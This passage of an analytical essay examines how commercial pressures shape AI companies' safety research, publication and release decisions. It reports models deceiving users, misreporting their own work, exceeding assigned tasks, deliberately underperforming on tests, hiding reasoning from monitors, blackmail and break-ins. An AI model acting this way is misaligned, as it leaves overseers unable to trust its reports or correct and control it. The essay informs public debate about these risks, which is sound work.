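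Amodei's account of recruiting also has a selection problem, because he hears from people who accepted a job at Anthropic, and they are more likely than others to admire what it does. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and that other companies then get an exaggerated idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

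Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, are a better test of the idea of a race to the top. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI then did the same. This fits the idea, although OpenAI was also under pressure because of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has yet given evaluators everything it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

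The hardest problem, which Amodei himself concedes, is that the lead that gives a company its influence also speeds up the field. He says that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is in practice running both races, and that each race encourages others to join. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works to some extent for a company in second place.

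So the disagreement is partly about quantities. On Amodei's argument, leading is worth it if the extra influence over rivals' safety practices outweighs the extra speed. Nobody has measured either well, and a company that wants to lead for commercial reasons has an obvious motive to judge the comparison in favor of leading.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Safety research can speed up development more directly through capability spillover, when it improves what models can do or how well they sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, developed an influential version in 2017 to teach a system goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, a language model that was good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. People preferred the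 answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same technique for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

The technique improves products because people comparing two answers usually prefer the one that is correct and useful as well as harmless. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues more generally that research on "human values" can amount to making models more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models.

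Whether this did more harm than good depends on what would have happened otherwise. AI companies badly wanted models that followed instructions, so someone would probably have found a similar method before long. In that case, safety researchers made ChatGPT arrive sooner, but it did not depend on them alone. They also gained a method for making models refuse dangerous requests. But ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field, which left less time to solve the problems that human feedback does not fix. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the safety researchers' work, so estimates of how much sooner ChatGPT arrived are mostly guesswork.

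Researchers can at least try to separate the effect of new work on safety from its effect on general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* distinguishes changes that improve safety alone from changes that improve both, and recommends that researchers report both effects. It also says that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened anyway.

*Safetywashing* (2024) applies this standard to safety benchmarks. The term means presenting work as safety progress when it does little for safety. Suppose a new model scores 75% on a test of truthfulness and its predecessor scored 60%. If models of similar general ability typically score 74%, nearly all of the improvement probably came from greater ability, and the developer's safety work may account for only one point. The paper advises developers not to claim better safety unless they have made differential progress,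 which in this example is the one point.

The other 14 points still have some value for users. A model that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction is dangerous, and a more capable model may make that mistake less often. *Safetywashing* even counts it as a success when a technique makes a safety property improve as models grow, because researchers can then move on to other problems. But the same growth in ability can make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so a higher truthfulness score does not show that the model is safer overall.

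The distinction also matters for more recent results. Astra produced far fewer misaligned outcomes than Sol in OpenAI's simulated office tasks. Some tasks had ambiguous instructions, so part of the improvement may come from better understanding what users meant. But Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, so one safety property got worse as the model became more capable. In their study of automated alignment research, Chen and colleagues discarded methods that clearly reduced general ability, a check that would catch a loss of capability but not a spillover.

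Many safety measures make models worse at something. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that training an assistant to be harmless can make it less helpful, and that reinforcement learning can make a model's responses less varied. It concludes that researchers understand these trade-offs poorly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring them in conditions as close as possible to real use. It gives the example of an AI that reasons in a form humans can read, which may be safer than one that does not but perform less well.

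Companies are likely to favor safety research that improves their products, because it often brings them the largest return. This research also tends to speed up development the most. Research that only reduces danger to people who aren't customers speeds up development less, but companies have less commercial reason to fund it.

### Safer steps taken faster

Even safety research with no spillover into capabilities can speed up development if it makes a company willing to move faster. This is risk compensation, or taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous.

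Suppose each new model carries a 2% chance of disaster and a company releases one a year. Over five years, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If safety research halves the risk of each release to 1% and the company responds by releasing two models a year, the five-year risk is 1 − 0.99^10, still 9.6%. If it releases three a year, the risk rises to 14%.

These totals cover a fixed five-year period. If it instead takes ten releases to reach a certain level of capability, however fast the company goes, the research cuts the total risk of getting there from 18% to 9.6%, even though the company arrives sooner. In this version, speed does harm mainly by leaving less time for other things that reduce risk, such as passing laws or making the later releases safer.

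Competition can lead a company to give up the extra safety, according to a model built by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model without the mathematics. "SPT" stands for safety-performance tradeoff. At any time, a company can make its system safer by accepting lower performance, or more capable by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lets it build a system with the same performance and less risk. But it can also use some of that gain to increase performance, and it has a strong reason to do so if the winner of the competition takes most of the reward. Its rivals face the same choice. In some cases, competition leaves the systems that companies release as risky as they were before the breakthrough.

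Companies can convert safety into performance only up to a point. If a company is already building the most capable system it can, making the system safer doesn't let it build a better one, so the risk falls. In the numerical example, if the engineers could make only seven releases in five years, the total risk would fall to 6.8%.

Surprisingly, the model implies that safety improvements reduce risk more reliably at a reckless company than at a moderately careful one. A reckless company is probably already close to the limit of what it can build, so any safety improvement it adopts reduces the risk. A moderately careful company has been holding back, and a small improvement may lead it to hold back less. In the model, only large improvements are certain to reduce risk at such a company.

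Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit of bicycle helmets and seat belts. In its model, total risk can end up higher than before a safety breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out capability spillover, the possibility that a safety improvement helps researchers build more capable systems. If they do, even a reckless company has room to take more risk.

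There is little direct evidence about AI companies, but OpenAI has explicitly connected safeguards with speed. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced work on alignment, the security of its research environments and the monitoring of models' reasoning, and presented these safeguards as guiding the pace of development. A company with such a policy will train its next model sooner if its safety researchers finish sooner. That isn't necessarily harmful risk compensation, because waiting for safeguards is better than not waiting, but it becomes harmful if the company moves faster than the safeguards justify.

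### Whether only cautious companies slow down

Some people argue that, without regulation, safety research slows down only the companies that are already cautious. Those companies adopt safety techniques, which cost money and reduce performance, while careless companies skip them, get ahead, and end up building the systems that matter most.

Safety measures can also slow development. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all of a company's work, the same machines could do about 17% less of everything else. A company whose computing power doubles every year would fall about three months behind. Constantin also reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

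But the argument doesn't distinguish using safety techniques from doing research on them. Without good techniques, a careful company has to take cruder precautions, such as delaying a model or keeping it away from useful tools. Research can make caution less of a burden. If OpenAI's researchers reduced the overhead of monitoring from 20% to 5%, OpenAI would lose less ground to its rivals, and the rivals would have less reason to do without monitoring. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this kind of work, in which researchers improve the performance of a safe design until companies give up little by choosing it.

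*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies racing to develop a new AI system. In this model, safety also depends on how much performance a company must give up for it. If the loss is small, companies stay safe even when they are closely matched. If the loss is large, which is more likely according to the paper, subsidies that help a lagging company catch up increase the risk, because both companies then sacrifice safety to win.

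The argument is therefore weak for techniques that cost little or improve the product. Human feedback, for example, spread without a law once it had proved commercially valuable. The argument is much stronger for expensive safeguards such as monitoring, long delays or limits on what a model may do. Binding rules are most useful for these safeguards because they hold competitors to the same standard, which removes most of the disadvantage of being careful. Companies outside the reach of the rules would still have an advantage.

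Anthropic seems to accept a version of this. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the prospectus for the company's planned IPO indicates that it will host embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of its programme for pacing the frontier has to apply across the industry.

### What the companies spent in 2026

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for TIME that OpenAI moved resources towards safety after the Hugging Face attack. The clearest published figure on staff is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that the workweeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. It came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and growth sped up significantly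 after the attack.

This is a substantial change, but a growth rate doesn't show the size of the effort. A team grows by about 77% whether it goes from 20 people to 35 or from 200 to 354. Workweeks also leave out the work of AI agents, which now do a good deal of the research at OpenAI. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. Researchers in the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

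When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So the number of safety staff is becoming a poorer guide to how much safety research a company can do. One would also need to know how much computing power those staff have, and how much goes to the teams making models more capable.

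Anthropic's prospectus shows how much money depends on capability. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* reports that the company is pressing ahead with its share offering despite growing concern about AI going rogue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. He describes the core of its business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to develop better AI. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

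A month later, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The two positions are compatible if the limits apply to everyone, or if Anthropic means to stop short of full recursive self-improvement. A company also has to warn investors in its prospectus about anything that could hurt the business, so the prospectus may overstate how much managers worry about rivals. Still, investors who buy shares based on the prospectus will expect new and better models, and a safety team that wants to delay one will be arguing against the company's stated plan.

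To do more safety research, companies have to take computing power from other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from capability research with taking it from customers, who would get slower or more limited services. Taking it from capability research delays dangerous capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. But the world also spends longer at each level of risk, and customers wait longer for better models. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

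Gan finds that when customers stand to gain a great deal from the finished technology, it is better to take computing power for safety research from them than from capability research, because they would lose more from a delay. When they stand to gain less, it makes sense to take it from both. In his main scenario, moving customers' computing power into safety research early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point.

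That is an argument against slowing capability research, but it comes from a simulation. Gan chose the starting probabilities as scenarios, and a different assumption about how quickly computing power turns into safety knowledge could change the result. He also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

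## Who decides what is studied, published and acted on

Computing power limits how much safety research a company can do, and managers choose which questions to fund. They can also review papers before publication, and they decide whether to change anything in response to the findings. At each of these points, a company can protect its own interests without anyone faking a result.

### Which questions the companies study

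For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from the companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Across all the generative AI research, the average company paper has 78 citations and the average university paper has 22. After allowing for topic, a company paper still has about 4.5 times the odds of being among the 1% most cited. Citations measure attention rather than quality, and some researchers may cite a company's paper because it describes a model they use. But what the companies choose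 to study strongly influences what everyone else reads and builds on.

Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for topics they consider high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, misinformation and hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). Only 4% of company papers covered any of these topics. Strauss and colleagues largely blame commercial incentives, because research on these harms could hurt sales or help someone suing the company.

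But the figure for universities was only 6%, and professors usually have no product to protect, so some of the neglect must have other causes. One is that the companies keep the records of how people use their models, which leaves outsiders with little to study. Strauss and colleagues also think that worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, has drawn researchers at companies and universities towards studying models and away from studying the products built on them.

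The individual topics are more informative than the totals. This table, calculated from their counts, shows how many of every 1,000 generative AI papers dealt with each topic.

| Topic | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 4 | 4 |
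| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

As a share of their output, companies publish twice as much as universities on accuracy and less than half as much on medicine and misinformation. This is roughly what one would expect if companies prefer problems that their customers notice, such as inaccuracy. The numbers are small, though, and the company figure for misinformation comes from eight papers. The two groups' shares hardly differ for flattery, persuasion and similar effects, and neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

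The count also misses a lot of company work. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where developers publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and their data end in March 2025. Their keyword search would miss a paper that used another term for misinformation, such as "influence operations". Companies also devote a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities do, 16% compared with 12%.

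What a company studies may also differ from what it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that he had seen more safety work at the company on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and political bias, than on theoretical ones. He added that OpenAI published little of this work, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that draws partly on conversations with current and former employees. If he is right, OpenAI was studying some of the everyday harms that Strauss and colleagues found missing, but it kept most of the results to itself, so only its own users could have benefited from them.

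Managers don't control the agenda completely. Senior researchers can often pick their own projects, while new recruits usually join existing ones. Ideas also come from outside the companies. The nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, research on preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and AI companies later took it up. But each company still decides whether to use an outsider's idea in its products.

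### What stays unpublished

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research secret. Publishing a way around the safeguards of a model already on sale would help other people bypass them. Publishing a better method for understanding models might also help a rival build stronger ones. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most of the unpublished work probably has more ordinary explanations. Writing a good paper takes time, and a busy team may decide that a small improvement isn't worth writing up.

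Some reasons for withholding safety research serve the company more than the public. Safety is a selling point, so a company may not want its competitors to have the same techniques. If it expects stricter laws, it can gain from being the only developer ready to comply. It may have found a safeguard that works but costs too much, and publishing would lead people to ask why the company isn't using it. A paper that describes a danger without a solution is also bad publicity.

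Outsiders often can't tell these motives apart. A manager who says a result would help attackers may be right and also have other reasons for not wanting to publish it.

The clearest reported case of tighter control is at Google DeepMind. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several staff members before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals.

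Strauss and colleagues found that published research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. This is consistent with the newspaper's account, but the company was also shifting from pure research towards its Gemini products, which could explain the drop without any change in review. The embargo wasn't aimed at safety research in particular. Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which runs to more than 100 pages, in 2025.

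Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, though he may be better than most at ignoring objections. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, and that it was much harder to publish work on a problem without offering a solution.

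In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team in the preceding months and that, according to its sources, the company had grown reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. Cunningham's complaint was about economic research, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research.

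Two Anthropic researchers describe more freedom to publish. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers are generally very free to publish, but that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it.

All this comes from a small number of people, most of whom spoke in 2025 or earlier. It is good evidence that companies hold back some safety research, sometimes to avoid embarrassment, but it is very little help in estimating how much.

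Secrecy has drawbacks even when the motive is innocent. A competitor may release a model that a withheld technique would have made safer, and researchers at different companies may spend months solving the same problem. University researchers may also avoid an obvious question because they assume a company has already answered it. Secrecy may also have a benefit, because a careless company that can't copy its rivals' safety work has to hire its own safety team, which leaves it with fewer people to make its models more capable.

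### Medicines, tobacco and self-driving cars

The best evidence of what happens when a company pays for research on its own product comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, compared studies of drugs and medical devices according to who paid for them. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

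The industry studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the treatment. The bias probably came from decisions those checks don't cover, such as which rival treatment to compare against and which results to publish.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every paper is honest and some report failures. Suppose a company tests a safeguard in 40 experiments and it works in 20. The company publishes 90% of the successes and 45% of the failures. Readers see 18 successes and 9 failures, and conclude that the safeguard works two-thirds of the time, when it worked in only half of the experiments.

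AI developers make many of the same choices, such as which older model to compare a new one with, which tests to run, and which result to put on the launch page. Outsiders have less information to check these choices against than they do in medicine. In the United States and Europe, a drug company has to register most of its trials in advance and give a regulator detailed results before it can sell the drug. The AI laws in California and New York require much less of developers.

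The comparison with drug companies is also too harsh because many AI safety researchers are looking for failures. A drug company usually runs a trial to win approval, so a bad result disappoints everyone involved. For these researchers, finding a serious failure builds their reputation, so they have a reason to argue for publishing it even if their employer dislikes the result.

Critics have compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954 American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research into smoking and health, then spent decades paying for work that sustained doubt about whether cigarettes caused cancer. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies similarly fund universities to look responsible, influence which questions academics ask, and find sympathetic experts. Their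 argument concerns academics who receive grants. A company's own researchers depend on it even more, but readers know whom they work for.

Tobacco companies denied that their products were dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies often talk about the dangers of theirs. Sceptics suspect that these warnings are partly a way of making the products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026), and that may well be part of the motive. But a chief executive who says publicly that his product could cause a catastrophe gives legislators and plaintiffs a statement they can use against him. Tobacco executives took great care to avoid making such statements.

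The self-driving car industry may be a closer match than either. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study in which Sandhaus and colleagues asked people in the industry why companies are reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage rather than something the public should have, and one called data "the new gold". These companies were keeping useful knowledge from rivals, not hiding evidence that their product was harmful, and that is also the most plausible worry about an AI company with a good safety team.

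### Findings that hurt the company

AI companies do publish results that embarrass them. Anthropic reported that its model resorted to blackmail, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test undetected. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its efforts to studying AI's risks and informing the public about them, even when this led people to accuse it of hype or of seeking regulatory capture (shaping regulation to serve the industry it is meant to control).

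A disclosure is better evidence of honesty if the company could have kept quiet. OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because the victim had already announced it. But an outsider would have had great trouble discovering how well Astra could evade its monitors, and OpenAI published those results when it launched the model. Anthropic also searched its old test records and found three intrusions, a search that is hard to explain if the company mainly wanted to avoid bad news.

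Companies make other disclosures partly for legal reasons. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, but companies can be sued if they fail to warn investors of a serious risk. California and New York laws now also cover system cards, as Anthropic notes in its policy proposals.

Anthropic goes beyond those laws by publishing risk reports, which describe the dangers from all of its models and activities together. It still chooses what to include in them, and the public version of its August 2026 report is redacted. Some redactions are surely sensible, since a full account of a company's defences would help attackers, but readers can't tell whether a particular redaction is sensible or just suits the company. Anthropic wants the law to require such reports from every frontier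 developer, along with regular assessments by independent evaluators. Those evaluators would help with this problem if they could read the unredacted reports.

### When a test stops a release

A company can publish a safety problem without fixing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it did the opposite with the next version.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model was meant to do more complicated tasks with less supervision. In late September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company said it had shelved the release. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain,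 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which summarises that interview, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI lost a product it could have shown to an audience of developers.

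This is the best example so far of company safety research changing what a company does. OpenAI's own staff ran the tests, and the company cancelled a planned launch because of the results. Without the tests, customers would probably have discovered the problem, in some cases after the model had done something they hadn't authorised and then misreported it.

This decision is weaker evidence that safety staff can overrule commercial interests. A model that exceeds its instructions and gives false reports is hard to sell as well as dangerous, because few businesses would want to delegate work to it. By contrast, most customers would never notice the weakness OpenAI accepted in GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less to a monitor. Two decisions are too few to show a pattern, but they fit the idea that companies act more readily on failures their customers can see. OpenAI was also under unusual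 scrutiny that month and had just paused some training after another incident.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. The next day it published a document saying that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). If OpenAI fixed the problems in those weeks, the safety process worked as it should. Evidence of a fix would have to come from the new model's performance on the tests that the old one failed.

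Much of what safety staff can change does not involve a decision about a release. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff let a test continue when they could have stopped the test. OpenAI has since made pausing the default after the most severe alerts, so a junior employee on a night shift is less likely to have to argue with a manager about whether an alarm is serious enough.

### Speaking up and resigning

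Employees who can't persuade their managers can appeal to the public. The largest attempt so far is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the letter, which called for tools to slow automated AI development. KEYT puts the number at nearly 1,400 and says the letter urged the US government to regulate the technology.

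An open letter with so many names is safer for each signer, since a company can hardly fire hundreds of its researchers. Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to the letter. But both companies were also investigating their models' break-ins at the time and had good reason to pause anyway, so nobody can say how much the letter contributed. In September Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan to slow development. That alone wouldn't mean he had accepted the employees' demands, but the plan does include limits on the pace of progress.

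Jacob Coxon acted alone when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*. He was not a safety researcher. KEYT calls him relatively junior, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So his resignation is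 evidence of what people inside the companies fear, but he was not exposing misconduct.

He had little to gain financially. He left two months before he would have owned his Anthropic shares outright, and his warning could also have reduced the value of the OpenAI shares he still owned.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues mattered more than his seniority. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Later that month, quoting Amodei's essay, he wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. At Anthropic, at least, a senior safety researcher can criticise the company in public and go on working there. That is to the company's credit, but Anthropic also keeps building models that its head of alignment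 science says it has no plan for.

Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and suggested that they might need to pause temporarily. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Anthropic replied that it had always acknowledged the dangers, pointed to its interpretability research, and argued that companies could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, citing the warnings of "the very people building this technology" and promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune.

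A company may use its safety research to reassure legislators, but its researchers can also alarm them, which critics of corporate safety research usually don't expect. The researchers' knowledge of unreleased models makes them hard to ignore, though companies can discourage them from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that they had signed. It stopped after a public outcry, as 80,000 Hours recounts. California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but it helps most when someone knows of a specific danger or violation, and Coxon's complaint was more general.

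### The models that stay inside

In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some think the problems are fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are, and researchers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

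Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it isn't a survey. Mills doesn't say how many work at each company or hold each view, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The headline's description of the models as "too powerful to ever release" goes further than the article's reporting.

Some of the technical claims are easier to believe because OpenAI has published similar findings. Mills' sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy monitors. OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra produced similar evidence, but they didn't show that the model misleads monitors on its own initiative, which is the more alarming part of the sources' account.

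In the replies Mills quotes, the companies don't dispute the account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Neither has announced a general halt, and OpenAI had released two new models the week before.

One option under debate is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so outsiders might learn less about a model that is never released. The company's own researchers would then be almost the only people able to warn about it, and they would have little outside evidence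 to support them if a manager disagreed.

Legislators reacted quickly. Casar, the Texas representative who wants a ban on uncontrollable AI, said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. On the same day, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price. Nothing shows that the article caused the fall, but a listed company has to consider how investors will react to bad news about safety, and so do employees paid partly in its shares.

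### Whether safety researchers should take these jobs

People who advise against doing safety research at an AI company accept that some of this research has been excellent, but think that most of the companies' safety work helps or excuses faster development. They also doubt that one person can change a company's direction. Many of these companies' founders cared a great deal about safety, but competition still pushed the companies to move fast.

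Supporters reply that safety research done inside a company can reach the most important models more directly. A university researcher has to write a paper and hope that someone at a company reads it and can persuade the right team to use it. Inside the company, a manager's job may include getting the same idea into the next model. Researchers there also have skilled colleagues nearby and enough computing power to run many small experiments as well as large ones. These advantages matter most if very powerful AI is only a few years away, because outside ideas would then have little time to spread.

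The two sides also disagree about warnings. Someone inside can warn others when a company is about to do something dangerous. But the company may show its most sensitive work only to senior staff. A person who goes public will probably lose access to that work, so most people get one chance and may wait too long for unmistakable proof. Events in 2026 suggest that this objection is too pessimistic in some respects. Coxon was junior and offered no secret evidence, but he still got the Senate's attention. The signers of the July letter spoke out without resigning.

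Resignations over safety can leave a safety team less cautious, because the people most likely to resign are the ones who care most about safety. Suppose 20 people on a team of 50 would oppose a risky release. Ten of them resign in protest, and the company hires ten replacements, two of whom would oppose such a release. The team still has 50 people, but only 12 of them would oppose it, down from 20. Supporters of working inside AI companies conclude that cautious people should take these jobs and keep them.

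That argument assumes that cautious staff have some influence while they stay. In spring 2024 several safety-focused employees left OpenAI, including very senior staff and members of its Superalignment team, after losing confidence that its leaders would give safety enough priority. If people in those positions couldn't change the company's priorities, a new recruit has little reason to expect to. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after they had gone, and that decision depended on people who were still there to run the tests.

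Employees have the most power when they act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, staff threatened to leave en masse, which helped bring him back. But those employees were defending the head of a company in which many of them held shares. People who want to delay a product will find it much harder to gather the same support, because they are asking colleagues to act against their own financial interests.

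If the best-qualified candidate turns down a safety job, someone less concerned about safety may take it. The candidate then has to find other work and may end up competing with other safety researchers for limited grants. Opponents of taking these jobs answer that company safety teams already have many more applicants than places, while policy work and independent evaluation need more people. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute can publicly challenge a company's claims, which may be difficult for its own staff. Some research, especially highly theoretical work, needs almost no inside access.

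How much weight each argument deserves depends on the job. Coxon helped make models more capable, so someone who thinks development is too fast can welcome his departure without wanting Hubinger to leave. It also depends on whether a researcher thinks the companies can be stopped from building dangerous systems. If they can't, the researcher has good reason to make those systems a little safer. A researcher who thinks a political effort could stop them may do more good by working on that, and may regard safety work inside the companies as a distraction.

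People's views may change after they join an AI company. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, but warns that people can adopt their colleagues' views for social reasons as well as because of good arguments. A new employee may come to take the dangers less seriously without noticing, or may learn that some of their original fears were wrong, and it is hard for them to tell which has happened.

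80,000 Hours advises people to join an AI company only if they are willing to leave should the work turn out to be harmful. Pay makes leaving harder, because salaries are high and companies often reward people for staying longer. After someone leaves, a government or an independent evaluator may hesitate to hire them if they still own shares in a company it has to judge. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares after four months. A safety researcher with several years of unvested shares would have much more to lose, and would probably know much more about what the company was doing.

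## Whether voluntary commitments hold

Employees can't protest that their company has broken a promise unless someone can tell that it has. If a company promised to publish a safety framework by 10 February, anyone can check whether it did. It is much harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise to "empower" its safety teams, because people can argue indefinitely about what that requires.

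The terms of voluntary commitments are sometimes secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary process in which the federal government reviews frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential, so the public can't yet know what participating companies have agreed to do. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked Trump in September to publish the framework.

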